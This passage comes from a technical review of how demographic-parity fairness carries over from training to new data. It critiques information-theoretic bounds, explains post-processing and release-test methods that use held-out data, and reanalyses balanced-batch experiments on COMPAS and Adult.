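Because the fairness risk always lies between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's lemma, correctly applied, gives G ≤ √(I/2). When I is one nat, this bound is 0.71, regardless of the sample size. Lemma 1 of the paper is a bound of this type with a constant twice as large. Laakom and colleagues turned to the variance because they wanted a bound that shrinks as the sample grows.

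### A valid bound for fixed group counts

McDiarmid's inequality, another standard result, provides the missing step if the sensitive attributes are held fixed. Its proof shows that if person i can change a function of independent people by at most c_i, whatever the others are like, then the centred function has an exponential moment of at most

exp(λ² × (sum of c_i²) / 8).

With the attributes fixed, nobody changes groups, so a person in a group of size n_t can move the fairness risk by at most 1/(n_t + 2). The rest of the derivation goes through as before and gives

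G ≤ √( ½ × [ n0/(n0 + 2)² + n1/(n1 + 2)² ] × I ),

where I is now conditional on the attributes. It measures what the model reveals about people's features to someone who already knows everybody's group. On average, this is no more than the information in Theorem 1.

| Group sizes | Theorem 1, one nat | McDiarmid's inequality, one nat |
|---|---|---|
| 500 and 500 | 0.089 | 0.045 |
| 900 and 100 | 0.244 | 0.073 |
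| 990 and 10 | 1.886 | 0.188 |

The valid bound is also smaller. Theorem 1 assumes that every person can change the gap by β, as if any of the 900 people in a large group could instead be in the small one. Once the attributes are fixed, only the 100 members of the small group have a large effect. Theorem 1 therefore overstates the effect of imbalance. Going from equal groups to groups of 900 and 100 multiplies its bound by 2.7, but the valid bound by only 1.6.

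In the example with two rules, the valid bound is 0.037 and the actual error is about 0.01. The bound can also be much tighter than one based on the number of rules. The bank that used application numbers chose among about 3 × 10²⁵ rules, which corresponds to 58.6 nats. But roughly 1.5% of the rules accept exactly 15 of the 50 people in each group of any given sample, so if the bank picks at random among those, its choice carries only about 4.2 nats of information about the sample. The bound is then 0.28, compared with an actual error of 0.070 and a margin of 1.59 from the union bound in the previous section.

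The repair covers studies that fix the group counts in advance, for example at 500 men and 500 women. It compares the training sample with new samples that have the same counts. When the counts are random, a complete proof needs a further term, because the model may depend on the counts in its training sample and a new sample will have different ones. One cannot simply apply McDiarmid's inequality with β, because the inequality needs a bound that holds for every possible sample, and β is large in samples where one group is nearly empty.

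For fixed counts, then, the full-sample bound in Theorem 1 is true but larger than necessary. For random counts, the published argument does not establish the bound, though it could still be true and have another proof.

No correction to the paper by Laakom and colleagues had appeared by February 2026. The preprint then had only one version, dated 9 June 2025, and the paper's entry in the proceedings of the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning lists no correction. Hellström and Durisi did publish a correction to their own information-theoretic bounds, after finding that an inequality they had shown for a fixed λ had to hold for all λ at once. *Generalization Bounds via Conditional f-Information* (Wang and Mao, 2024) may offer a way around the problem. It proves bounds without limiting the logarithm of the exponential moment, though its approach would need adapting to a difference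 between group means.

### Bounds from subsets of the sample

The general form of Theorem 1 averages bounds over subsets of the sample. One chooses a subset size m between 2 and n, then computes the bound for every subset of m people, replacing n with m and using the information that the model contains about that subset. The model contains less information about a few people than about the whole sample, but β is larger for small subsets. For ordinary losses, subsets of one person give the tightest bounds. Laakom and colleagues treat m as a free choice and note that m = n leaves only one term to estimate.

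The proof has a second problem when m is less than n, because it replaces the generalisation error on the full sample with the average error over subsets. The two are equal for an average of individual losses, but not for a parity gap.

In the example of the bank with the application numbers, 30% of each group are accepted in the training sample. Two people drawn at random, one from each group, get different decisions 42% of the time, both in the training sample and among new applicants. For two people from the same group, the smoothed gap averages 0.15 in both cases. The average gap over pairs is therefore the same in training as on new data, although the gap in the full sample rises from 0 to 0.070.

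The published formula fails here as well. The rule was chosen for a property of the whole sample, so a single pair of applicants carries very little information about which rule the bank picked, at most about 0.0002 nats. With m = 2 the formula gives a limit of roughly 0.01 or less, well below the true error. Only the case m = n, where there is one subset and nothing to replace, avoids this problem.

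### Versions for large models

Even a correct form of Theorem 1 would be hard to apply to a neural network. A network may have millions of weights, and nobody can estimate the mutual information between that many weights and a data set from a limited number of training runs. If training is deterministic and the weights vary continuously with continuous data, the mutual information is infinite.

Conditional mutual information is always finite. It uses the paired design of Definition 2, treats everyone's data as known, and measures how much the model reveals about the n coin tosses that decided who in each pair was used for training and who for testing. This is at most n × ln 2 nats, because each toss has two possible results. Steinke and Zakynthinou introduced this approach in 2020 for ordinary losses.

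Theorem 2 of Laakom and colleagues gives the version of the bound for model weights. Swapping the two members of a pair can change both the training gap and the test gap, so β becomes a sum of four terms, one for each group in each sample. With 500 people per group in both samples, one nat of information gives a limit of 0.178. The proof again uses Hoeffding's lemma to get from variance to exponential moments. If both members of every pair belong to the same group, McDiarmid's inequality can again replace that step, which halves the limit to 0.089.

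The next three theorems keep the four-term factor and reduce the information. They rely on the data processing inequality, under which a calculation on a quantity cannot add information about its source.

- Theorem 3 replaces the weights with the model's predictions for all 2n people. Two networks with different weights but identical predictions now count as the same.
- Theorem 4 replaces the predictions with two fairness risks, one for the first members of the pairs and one for the second members.
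- Theorem 5 uses a single number and a single coin toss. Once it is known which tosses agree with the first one, only two divisions of the people into training and test samples remain, and they are mirror images. The number is the fairness risk on one half minus the risk on the other, and the first toss determines which half was the training sample.

The bound in Theorem 5 is by far the easiest to estimate because it needs only the mutual information between one number and one yes/no variable. Laakom and colleagues calculate it for neural networks in their experiments.

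The last two theorems have smaller information terms, but their bounds do not hold. With the full sample, the information in Theorem 5 is at most ln 2, because it concerns one coin toss. For groups of 500, the bound is therefore at most about 0.15, however the bank trains its model. A model that memorises its training data can have a much larger error. For example, a model could accept everyone it saw in training and, among new people, accept everyone with T = 0 and refuse everyone with T = 1. Its risk would be 0 on the training sample and 0.996 on the test sample.

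The following table gives the limits for this model when there are 500 pairs from each group.

| Version | What the model reveals through | Information in nats | Limit | True error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theorem 2 | Its weights | 693 | 4.7 | 0.996 |
| Theorem 3 | Its predictions for all 2,000 people | 347 | 3.3 | 0.996 |
| Theorem 4 | The risks among first and second members of pairs | 3.8 | 0.35 | 0.996 |
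| Theorem 5 | The difference between the risks on the two halves | 0.69 | 0.15 | 0.996 |

The bounds from Theorems 2 and 3 are true but useless, because they are at least 1 and no error can exceed 1. The other two bounds are false. Random pairing would change some of the figures but not this conclusion.

Theorem 4 fails because a parity gap is not made up of individual losses. With an ordinary loss, anyone who knows the coin tosses can tell which losses come from the training sample. But the parity gap among the first members of the pairs, about half of whom were in the training sample, cannot be separated into training and non-training parts.

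In Theorem 5, the proof makes one coin toss independent of the model and then uses a limit that holds only if all n tosses are independent of it. In the example, the model still depends on the other 999 tosses, so the difference between the two risks stays at 0.996 in size instead of shrinking to chance level. A correct argument can use only the fact that the difference lies between −1 and 1. It gives

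G ≤ √(2 × I),

which is 1.18 for the memorising model. This bound is just as easy to estimate, but it has no factor for group sizes, so it improves with more data only if the information falls.

Experiments may not reveal that Theorem 5 fails. When a model overfits only slightly, chance differences between the two halves partly hide which one was the training sample. The information is then small, as it should be, and the published limit can lie above the true error. A limit that holds in such runs still offers no guarantee when a model overfits badly, which is when a bank most needs one.

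### From the training gap to the population gap

Zamani and colleagues bound a different quantity, the average absolute difference between the training gap and the population parity gap. Their Theorem 14 assumes that the model reveals at most κ nats about the features and sensitive attributes in the training sample, taken together. If p0 and p1 are the two groups' shares of the population, then

E| population gap − training gap | ≤ (1/p0 + 1/p1) × √( (κ + ln 2) / (2n) ).

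The training gap here is their version with expected group counts in the denominators, so each person contributes between 0 and 1/p_t to a group's term. Hoeffding's lemma then applies, because the range is known and the denominators don't depend on the random group counts. The Donsker–Varadhan argument bounds the error in each group's term, and by the triangle inequality, the error in the gap is at most the sum of the two bounds.

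The extra ln 2 comes from bounding an absolute difference. Errors in opposite directions could cancel in a signed average, so the proof attaches a plus or minus sign to the model to record the direction of the error. This sign can reveal at most ln 2 more about the sample.

With 1,000 people and κ = 1, the limit is 0.116 for equal groups and 0.323 for shares of 90% and 10%. These limits are higher than the 0.045 and 0.073 from McDiarmid's inequality, but they also include the ordinary sampling error of the training gap. Even at κ = 0, the limit for equal groups is 0.075. Some allowance is necessary because a model chosen in advance that accepts 30% of each group has an average absolute difference of about 0.028.

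The theorem can also guide how much data to collect. For a transfer error of at most 0.05 at κ = 1, about 5,400 people are enough if the groups are equal in size, and about 41,800 if one group makes up 10%. Zamani and colleagues point out that a rare group's average is less certain, so the dependence on small groups is not an artefact of information theory. But the size of the penalty comes partly from the method. For a group of 1%, the factor 1/p0 + 1/p1 is about 25 times its value for equal groups, while the standard error of the difference between two group means is only about five times as large.

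The result also applies to a model that a bank updates repeatedly on the same data. κ is then the sum of what each update reveals about the data, given everything released before it. Ten updates of one nat each raise κ to 10 and the limit for 1,000 people in equal groups to 0.29. The sum must include everything that influenced later choices, such as acceptance rates by group on the training data or a decision to stop early. If the bank looks at 20 versions and publishes one, it must count what all 20 revealed, unless it can show directly that the final choice reveals less.

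Some methods for fair learning limit only what the model reveals about the sensitive attributes. Zamani and colleagues warn that such a model can still adapt closely to the other features and overfit its measured parity gap.

Suppose application numbers are random and unrelated to group membership, the sensitive attribute. A bank stores the numbers of its 1,000 training applicants and accepts all of them. It accepts anyone else only if they live in a certain district, which is home to 80% of one group and 30% of the other. The stored list contains no information about the training applicants' group membership. The acceptance rate in training is 100% for both groups, yet the gap among new applicants is 0.50. This is consistent with the theorem because κ also includes information about features. If the numbers range up to a million, the list alone contains about 7,900 nats of information about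 them.

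## Methods that secure parity with held-out data

The bank that memorised its training applicants could have found its parity gap of 0.50 by running the model on a few hundred other people. Demographic parity does not use labels, so the bank needs only these people's features and group membership to check and correct the gap. *Fairness Meets Privacy* (Say, Denis and Pinot, 2025) calls this a distinctive advantage of the criterion.

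The advantage is large for a lender. A bank never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid, but it can still use their data, along with data on recent borrowers, to balance its acceptance rates if it has recorded everyone's group. With 1,000 of these people from each group, it can keep the population parity gap below about 0.10 with 95% confidence, however complex the model is.

### Correcting a finished model

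*Fairness guarantees in multi-class classification with demographic parity* (Denis, Elie and colleagues, 2024) presents a method for correcting any model that outputs probabilities for two or more outcomes. An earlier version, *Fairness guarantee in multi-class classification* (2021), sets out the steps for two groups.

The bank first uses labelled people to fit a score p_k(x, t), the estimated probability of outcome k for somebody with features x in group t. Any learning algorithm will do. The bank then takes a separate sample of N unlabelled people and chooses one shift, b_k, for each outcome. The corrected model gives a person in group t the outcome with the largest value of

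s_t × p_k(x, t) ± b_k,

where s_t is the group's share of the unlabelled sample, and the sign is plus for one group and minus for the other.

To find the shifts, the bank takes each person's largest value, averages these within each group, and minimises the sum of the two averages. The slope of this sum with respect to b_k equals the difference between the shares of the two groups that receive outcome k, so the shares are equal at the minimum, where the slope is zero. To allow a tolerance ε, the bank adds ε times the total size of the shifts before minimising. The correction then reduces the gap only to ε and leaves a model already within the tolerance unchanged.

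With two outcomes, the method amounts to a separate cut-off for each group. Suppose the chances of repayment are spread evenly from 0 to 1 in the bank's larger group and from 0 to 0.6 in its smaller one, so the base rates are still 50% and 30%. A cut-off of 0.5 accepts 50% of the larger group and 17% of the smaller. To reach exact parity, the method raises the larger group's cut-off to 0.595 and lowers the smaller group's to 0.357, which accepts 40.5% of each. The smaller group's cut-off moves further because changing that group's acceptance rate by one percentage point alters fewer decisions and so reduces accuracy less.

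Tied scores can prevent the groups' acceptance rates from matching. If a decision tree gives 30% of a group the same score, any cut-off accepts all of those people or none. Denis and colleagues therefore break ties by adding a random number to every score, between 0 and 0.00001 in their experiments. The drawback is that two applicants from the same group with identical records can receive different decisions.

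### How large a gap can remain

Denis and colleagues proved that the corrected model's population parity gap is on average at most

ε + C/√N,

where C depends only on the number of possible outcomes and the smaller group's share of the population. The guarantee makes no assumption about the scores. Bad scores make the decisions less accurate but do not weaken the limit on the gap, because the unlabelled sample determines only the shifts and the group shares.

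The proof by Say and colleagues shows more directly how the limit depends on the smaller group. If that group has m members in the unlabelled sample, the expected sampling error is at most 2.51/√m, apart from a small term for ties. This limit is 0.25 for 100 members, 0.079 for 1,000 and 0.025 for 10,000. Adding people from the larger group does not lower it.

The bound comes from the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, which limits the error in a group's acceptance rate at every cut-off simultaneously. For two outcomes and 1,000 people per group, it gives a total margin of 0.094 at 95% confidence. This equals the Hoeffding margin for a single classifier fixed in advance, so searching for the best cut-offs does not widen the margin in this bound. Searching through a million arbitrary rules raised the Hoeffding margin to 0.19.

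Denis and colleagues also give a high-probability theorem with explicit constants, but these are much too large for practical use. With two outcomes and 95% confidence, the theorem's margin is about 0.91 when the smaller group has 1,000 people, and falls to 0.05 only when that group has about 330,000.

For three or more outcomes, both proofs contain a faulty step. A person receives an outcome only if it beats every other outcome. Denis and colleagues limit the error in how often this happens by adding up the errors for each competing outcome, and Say and colleagues treat all the competing outcomes as if they had the same shift. Neither step is valid in general, because a sample can match the population on each comparison but differ from it in how often one outcome wins all of them. Standard results on uniform convergence cover such joint events, so the 1/√m rate still holds, with a constant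 that grows with the number of outcomes.

Say and colleagues mainly aimed to combine parity with differential privacy, which limits how much a published model can reveal about any one person. They add random noise to the group shares and to each step of the search for the shifts. With suitable settings, the excess over ε is of order log N/√N, only slightly worse than without privacy. In tests on 10,000 artificial records, the private version stayed close to the non-private one. Those tests used only 100 search steps and very little smoothing of the function being minimised. At such settings, the theorem's allowance for an incomplete search is far above 1, so the good results are experimental evidence only.

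### Why the sample must be separate

An institution with no spare unlabelled data has to split its labelled data and ignore the labels in one part. Denis and colleagues compared results with and without this split, using 5,000 artificial records with six possible outcomes and random forests, which combine many decision trees. With the split, they used 3,000 records to train the forest, 1,000 to set the shifts and 1,000 to test the result. Without it, they used the same 4,000 records both to train the forest and to set the shifts. Over 30 repetitions, the corrected model without a split could be even further from parity on the test records than a model with no correction.

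The likely reason is that a forest's scores are more confident for its training records than for new ones. Shifts that balance the overconfident training scores therefore don't balance the scores of new people.

Splitting leaves fewer labelled people for fitting, but this may reduce accuracy only slightly. In the theory of Denis and colleagues, if the true probabilities vary smoothly with d features, the error in the scores shrinks at the rate n^(−1/(2+d)), where n is the number of labelled people. With ten features, losing a fifth of the labelled people raises this term by only 2%. The same slow rate means that more labelled data would help little, whereas the unlabelled term halves when the number of unlabelled people quadruples. On two real data sets with fewer than 2,000 records each, the method was at least competitive with methods that trained on all the labelled data.

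### Enforcing parity during training

Woodworth and colleagues trained a model for equalised odds on one half of the data and corrected it on the other. Cotter, Gupta and colleagues (2018), in *Training Well-Generalizing Classifiers for Fairness Metrics and Other Data-Dependent Constraints*, later extended the use of two samples to constraints in general, including demographic parity, where a simple correction after training may be unavailable or may reduce accuracy too much.

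One method trains the model as a game between two players, as Agarwal and colleagues do, but gives each player a different sample. The first player fits the model on the training sample. The second measures the demographic parity gap on a separate validation sample and increases the weight of the unfairness penalty when that gap is too large. Methods that only add a penalty to training normally use the same sample to fit the model and measure the gap.

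The validation sample can influence the model only through the penalty weights. In the version that is easiest to analyse, these weights come from a finite grid, and the training sample alone determines the model for each grid point. The validation sample then determines only which of these models is selected, so the union bound has to cover just one model per grid point. With 1,000 grid points and 1,000 validation people per group, the bound gives a margin of 0.15, even if each model is a network with millions of parameters. The number of grid points needed rises steeply with the number of constraints, so the method works better for a few groups than for many.

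Cotter and colleagues compared their bounds with those for training on a single sample, where the bound on the constraint violation grows with the complexity of the model class. Using a separate validation sample removes this dependence, because the bound then depends on the error in that sample, which they bound independently of the model class's complexity. Their bound on the loss of accuracy still depends on both samples. They also tested simplified versions of the method that their theorems don't cover, and found that separate samples made the constraints hold better on new data.

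### Releasing a model only if it passes a test

*Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines* (Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues, 2019) proposed algorithms that, unlike the methods above, may return no model. The team calls them "Seldonian" after Isaac Asimov's character Hari Seldon. The user specifies a constraint and an acceptable probability of failure. The algorithm fits a candidate model on one part of the data and uses the reserved part to compute a confidence limit on the candidate's unfairness. It returns the candidate if the limit meets the constraint, and otherwise reports that it found no solution.

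Suppose the bank wants a population gap of at most 0.10 with 95% confidence and reserves 1,000 people from each group. With the Hoeffding margin of 0.094, a candidate passes only if its gap in the reserved sample is about 0.006 or less. Even a model that accepts 30% of each group in the population would pass only about one time in four. With 5,000 reserved people per group, the margin falls to 0.042 and that model would almost always pass. A sharper test would also help, since the normal approximation gives a margin of about 0.040 with only 1,000 people per group.

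The 5% limits how often the whole procedure releases a model that violates the constraint, not the share of released models that violate it. If the bank's fitting method always produces models with a gap of 0.20, at most 5% of its attempts will pass the test, but every model that passes will violate the constraint. Repeated "no solution" results are therefore a reason to doubt an eventual pass.

The project's web page at UMass Amherst describes an experiment with records of 43,303 students. Three standard algorithms (linear regression, a neural network and a random forest) used entrance exam scores to predict students' grade averages over their first three semesters. On average, their predictions were too high for men and too low for women. Thomas and colleagues reported that, in their experiments, algorithms built with their framework avoided the undesirable behaviour of standard algorithms.

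This comparison uses prediction errors, so it requires the students' actual grades and does not test demographic parity. If women earn higher grades on average, a model with equal average errors will also predict higher grades for them. The same release test can be used for parity without the actual grades.

### Using held-out people more than once

The bank sets its cut-offs to make the gap close to zero in an unlabelled sample, so the gap in that sample is no longer evidence of the gap in the wider population. The bank can either rely on the theorem or check the result on a third sample, which requires data on more people.

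Release tests have a similar problem. Suppose the bank tests 20 models on the same reserved people and releases the first one that passes. Each test may have a 5% chance of passing a model it should reject, so the chance of at least one such mistake could be far above 5%. Dividing each test's failure probability by 20, to 0.25%, keeps the overall chance at or below 5% but raises the margin for 1,000 people per group from 0.094 to 0.121.

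This correction also works if the bank designs each new model after the previous one has failed, as long as it learns only that the model failed. The bank then designs each model knowing only that all the earlier ones failed, so the training data and the bank's plans determine all 20 in advance. If the bank also sees the exact gap each time, it can adapt its next model to the reserved people in many more ways, and dividing by 20 is no longer enough. Cotter and colleagues gave a related warning that tuning their own method on a validation sample can overfit that sample too.

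*Regression under demographic parity constraints via unlabeled post-processing* (2024) reuses data in a less obvious way. Its method processes unlabelled data one person at a time, and its theorem shows that unfairness falls like 1/√T, where T is the number of people processed. In the experiments, making several passes over the same people and counting each pass towards T gave a significant improvement. However, the theorem assumes that each person is drawn independently. A hundred passes over 1,000 people make T equal to 100,000 and may bring the search closer to its optimum, but the sampling error is still that of 1,000 people.

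A lender gets new applicants every month, and using their data is better than reusing old held-out data. The lender can use it to reset its cut-offs or run another test, even before the applicants have repayment records. Recent applicants are also more likely to resemble future ones.

### Group membership and numerical predictions

The method of Denis and colleagues needs each person's group at prediction time and applies different cut-offs to different groups, which Kamiran and Calders considered unacceptable in many applications. Say and colleagues left the case where the model sees only the other features as an open challenge. Zhang and colleagues offer a correction for it. They replace actual membership with an estimate, p_a(x), of the probability that a person with features x belongs to group a. For demographic parity, the adjusted score for outcome k is

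η_k(x) + the sum over groups a of λ_ka × (1 − p_a(x)/ω_a),

where η_k(x) is the probability of the outcome given the features, ω_a is the group's share of the population and the λs are the shifts. If a person's features reveal nothing about their group, p_a(x) equals ω_a and the score stays the same. A member of the smaller group whose record looks typical of the larger group gets roughly the larger group's adjustment.

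The earlier guarantee holds for any scores, but here poor estimates of group membership may cause the shifts to balance the wrong quantities and leave a real gap. Zhang and colleagues also avoid the assumption that scores have no ties. Their classifier can choose at random among outcomes, giving higher probabilities to those with higher adjusted scores.

For numerical predictions, such as salaries, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Fair Regression under Demographic Parity*, require full independence, so the whole distribution of predictions, not just the mean, must be the same in both groups. They fit a predictor for each group, then convert each person's prediction into a rank within their group and give people with the same rank the same final prediction. To minimise squared error, they use the average of the two groups' predictions at that rank, weighted by group size. If the 70th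 percentile of predicted salaries is $50,000 in a group with 60% of the population and $40,000 in the other, everyone at the 70th percentile of their group gets a final prediction of $46,000.

Earlier methods mostly handled squared error, whereas Feng and colleagues cover many other loss functions. If an institution estimates the ranks on 1,000 held-out people per group, the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality again gives a margin of about 0.094 at 95% confidence, which bounds the gap in acceptance rates at every possible cut-off at once. The method still needs each person's group to make a prediction.

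## Training experiments on benchmark data

The methods in the previous section use up data, so an institution needs them only if parity from ordinary training fails to carry over to new people. Experiments on public data sets measure how often that happens. Neural networks trained on a few hundred people come closer to parity on their training data than on new data, but chance alone could account for much of the difference in samples of that size.

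### How an experiment works

A researcher takes a data set that records each person's features, group and label, and splits it at random into a training set and a test set. The researcher trains a model on the training set, computes its parity gap on both sets, and repeats the process with new splits and new random seeds. A seed fixes the random numbers used in training, such as the model's starting weights.

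*FFB* (Han, Chi and colleagues, 2023) standardised this procedure for methods that act during training, and Laakom and colleagues followed its protocol. Both used the COMPAS and Adult datasets. In the version they used, COMPAS covers 6,172 criminal defendants, of whom 19% are women and 45% reoffended within two years. Adult covers 45,222 people, with 32% in the smaller gender group and 10% in the smaller racial group.

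The baseline network learns only to predict the label. The other methods minimise

classification loss + λ × penalty,

where λ sets the weight on fairness. They differ in the penalty.

- The difference penalty is the absolute difference between the two groups' mean scores, so it is zero under mean parity.
- HSIC, the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion, compares whole distributions of scores. For two groups with shares p0 and p1, it equals a constant times (p0 × p1)² × D², where D is a distance between the groups' score distributions. With a suitable choice of distance, it is zero only under full independence.
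- Prejudice Remover penalises the mutual information between the prediction and the sensitive attribute.

The same λ can have very different effects with different penalties. For yes-or-no decisions on COMPAS with a gap of 0.134 between men and women, the difference penalty is 0.134, but the mutual information, which Prejudice Remover penalises, is only about 0.006 nats. Prejudice Remover therefore needs a much larger λ to have a comparable effect.

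Training also needs a smooth penalty, because a yes-or-no decision jumps from 0 to 1 and doesn't show which small change would help. *Understanding Fairness Surrogate Functions in Algorithmic Fairness* (Yao, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) examines the drawbacks of using a smooth substitute for the decision. One popular substitute compares the groups' average distance from the decision boundary. Suppose all ten people in one group are 0.1 above the boundary, while nine people in the other group are 0.1 below it and one is 1.9 above it. Both averages are 0.1, so the penalty is zero, yet the model accepts 100% of the first group and 10% of the second. This inequality is already present in the training data, and a larger sample would not remove it. Yao and colleagues recommend substitutes with a limited range, which stop people far from the boundary from dominating the average.

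### Overfitting on COMPAS and Adult

For each training size n, Laakom and colleagues drew 2n people from the data set 21 times. They randomly split each draw into training and test halves 50 times, giving 1,050 training runs per point on their graphs. They reported the mean and standard deviation of the 21 results.

The number of runs makes the averages precise for these data sets, but the runs reuse the same people. At n = 2,500, each draw contains 5,000 of the 6,172 people in COMPAS, so any two draws share about 81% of their members. The spread among the 21 results therefore understates how much the findings would vary in a new group of defendants.

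On COMPAS with gender as the sensitive attribute, the baseline and all three penalties had larger gaps on test data than on training data, especially when n was small. Some penalties slightly reduced this generalisation error, and others increased it, sometimes to twice the baseline's.

A penalty can increase the generalisation error without making long-run inequality worse. Suppose a training sample has 250 people, about 48 of them women, and a classifier predicts reoffending for 45% of people. Even if its long-run rates are equal for men and women, a new sample of this size will show an average gap of about 0.064, the finite-sample bias. A penalty that pushes the training gap to zero therefore produces a generalisation error of about 0.06 even if it removes the long-run gap entirely. The baseline has a long-run gap of about 0.13, and chance adds only about 0.003 to a gap of that size. A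 successful penalty can therefore easily double the baseline's generalisation error while lowering the test gap.

Laakom and colleagues also compared the measured errors with the bound in their Theorem 5. The bound was above the error in their runs, and a scatter plot showed a strong linear relationship between the two. They took this as validation of the theory. However, the theorem fails for models that memorise their data, as explained in the section on information bounds, so these results show only that the networks did not overfit badly enough to violate the bound.

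The bound and the measured error track each other closely partly because both fall as the sample grows. For COMPAS by gender, the bound is roughly 0.56√I for 250 people and 0.18√I for 2,500, where I is the estimated information in nats, so it would fall by about two thirds even if the information stayed the same. Noise also affects the bound, because each estimate of I comes from only 50 splits. If the true value were zero and the estimate 0.01, the calculated bound would be 0.056 for 250 people. Laakom and colleagues tried four estimators and used the most robust one.

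### Balanced batches

Networks train on small batches of people, and a random batch from COMPAS contains about four men for every woman. Laakom and colleagues proposed taking half of each batch from each group. The following table gives their average test gaps for COMPAS by gender. The first row, calculated for comparison, is the average gap that chance would produce in a test sample of the same size if a classifier's long-run rate of predicting reoffending were 45% for both men and women.

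| Method | n = 250 | n = 500 | n = 1,000 | n = 2,500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance alone | 0.064 | 0.045 | 0.032 | 0.020 |
| Difference penalty | 0.056 | 0.044 | 0.035 | 0.026 |
| Difference penalty, balanced batches | 0.042 | 0.025 | 0.009 | 0.003 |
| HSIC | 0.101 | 0.098 | 0.101 | 0.098 |
| HSIC, balanced batches | 0.059 | 0.044 | 0.022 | 0.008 |
| Prejudice Remover | 0.128 | 0.134 | 0.138 | 0.136 |
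| Prejudice Remover, balanced batches | 0.106 | 0.119 | 0.125 | 0.126 |

With 2,500 people, balancing cut the test gap from 0.026 to 0.003 for the difference penalty and from 0.098 to 0.008 for HSIC, but only from 0.136 to 0.126 for Prejudice Remover. Laakom and colleagues present these results as support for their theory, in which unequal group sizes increase the generalisation error.

The table contains test gaps, though, and a test gap can fall because the training gap fell. The HSIC results suggest that this happened. With ordinary batches, the HSIC test gap was about 0.10 at every sample size from 250 to 2,500 people. Overfitting should shrink with more data, so most of this gap must have been present in training too. Balancing also lowered the HSIC gap more with 2,500 people (by 0.090) than with 250 (by 0.042), even though overfitting is weaker in larger samples.

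Balancing also doesn't change the quantity in the theorem, the number of people from each group in the training sample. A sample of 2,500 still contains about 476 women and 2,024 men, however often training uses each of them. Zamani and colleagues likewise tie the transfer of parity to how much the model depends on its data and how large each group is. Balanced batches don't change the group sizes and could increase the dependence, because training now uses each woman's record about four times as often as each man's.

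A simpler explanation is that balancing strengthens the penalty. HSIC contains the factor (p0 × p1)², which is 0.024 for the usual mix of men and women in COMPAS and 0.0625 for equal numbers. Balancing thus multiplies the penalty by 2.6 for the same difference between the groups. It also makes the penalty less noisy. In a batch of 100 people, the average gap from chance alone is about 0.10 with 19 women and 0.08 with 50. Balancing also makes errors about women count for half of the classification loss instead of 19%.

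The lowest gaps raise a different concern because they are smaller than random sampling should produce. At n = 2,500, the test sample comes from the 3,672 people outside the training sample. Even if a classifier predicted reoffending for exactly 45% of each group among those 3,672, random test samples would show an average gap of about 0.011. To average only 0.003, it would have to give about 98% of people the same prediction, or give everyone the same prediction in most runs. This calculation assumes that the table averages absolute gaps in yes-or-no decisions. If it uses scores instead, the scores must have had a standard deviation of roughly 0.13 or less.

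The published figures are closer to gaps in decisions than to gaps in mean scores. Han and colleagues found a gap of 0.134 in the decisions of a network without a penalty, close to the 0.136 for Prejudice Remover. The gap in mean scores could be at most 0.058, which was their measure of the difference between the groups' score distributions.

Accuracy would help show whether balancing the batches does more than a stronger penalty would. On COMPAS, a model that gives everyone the same prediction is right about 55% of the time, compared with 67% for the network without a penalty. Laakom and colleagues plot test accuracy and generalisation error for the balanced runs on COMPAS by gender, but give no numbers and do not discuss whether balancing reduced accuracy. A better test would vary the penalty weight λ with and without balancing and compare the gaps at equal accuracy. Han and colleagues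 found that a larger λ usually reduces the gap, so increasing λ might give the same improvement with ordinary batches.

On COMPAS, Prejudice Remover's gap is about the same as that of a network without a penalty. The penalty therefore had little effect for balancing to strengthen, which also explains why balancing changed the results so little. On Adult, where the method did work, balancing with 20,000 people reduced its gap from 0.026 to 0.007 for gender and from 0.031 to 0.006 for race.

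The Adult results are better evidence that balanced batches help. The gaps there are large enough to be compatible with a working classifier, and balancing reduced them for every method. For the difference penalty, the gap fell from 0.038 to 0.020 for gender and from 0.084 to 0.063 for race. But in most cases the gaps barely changed between 7,500 and 20,000 people, with or without balancing, so here too balancing seems to have strengthened the penalty rather than reduced overfitting.

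### Earlier experiments and later tests

The idea that large networks overfit to fairness goals is older than the term "fairness overfitting". In *Technical Challenges for Training Fair Neural Networks*, Cherepanova, Nanda and colleagues (2021) trained a large network to detect five conditions in chest X-rays. They split 223,413 images into 80% for training and 20% for validation, and tested on a separate set of 234 images labelled by radiologists. One of their penalties targets the ratio form of demographic parity.

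They reported the AUC rather than parity gaps. The AUC is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a random patient with the condition than to a random patient without it. The table shows the average difference in AUC between men and women.

| Training method | Training | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 0.002 | 0.007 | 0.047 |
| Parity penalty | 0.004 | 0.011 | 0.076 |
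| Equalised odds penalty | 0.002 | 0.007 | 0.087 |
| Equal loss penalty | 0.003 | 0.005 | 0.028 |

Cherepanova and colleagues concluded that penalties can leave a network less fair on test data than no penalty. The first four methods did not train the network on the validation images either, and the results on those images suggest a milder conclusion. With the parity penalty, the gap rose by only 0.007 from training to validation and then by 0.065 from validation to test. The test set has about 105 images of women, and only some of them show any given condition, so its AUC figures are imprecise. Its labels also came from a different process. Even the network without a penalty had a gap nearly seven times as large on the test set as on the validation set.

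They attributed the small training gaps to the network's near-perfect predictions for both sexes on its training images, which left the penalties little to correct. This explanation applies to criteria that compare accuracy or errors, but not to demographic parity. Even a perfect classifier has a parity gap when base rates differ, so a parity penalty still has something to correct after the network has memorised the data.

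A second experiment, on face recognition, gives stronger evidence of overfitting. Cherepanova and colleagues changed the training objective so that the network would separate women's faces more clearly. On new photographs of people in the training data, the accuracy gap between men and women fell from 6.3 to 1.4 percentage points. On photographs of 1,000 people who were not in the training data, it rose from 4.2 to 8.1 points. The gap narrowed only for people in the training data, so a validation set containing the same people could not reveal the overfitting.

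They also tried computing the penalty on held-out images, but this failed too. The network could overfit these images as well, because they were used to adjust the network itself, whereas validation data in the method of Cotter and colleagues influence only a few penalty weights. *Last-Layer Fairness Fine-tuning is Simple and Effective for Neural Networks* (2023) responded to these failures by adjusting only the final layer of a network.

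Chuang and Mroueh (2021), in *Fair Mixup*, responded with a different penalty. They blend a person from each group into an artificial person with features

t × x0 + (1 − t) × x1,

where t runs from 0 to 1. Let μ(t) be the model's average prediction for such blends. The parity gap is the difference between μ(0) and μ(1), whereas Fair Mixup penalises all the rises and falls of μ along the way. If the average starts at 0.30, rises to 0.50 and returns to 0.30, the gap is zero but the penalty is 0.40. The penalty is never smaller than the gap, and a model cannot avoid it by matching the two end points alone.

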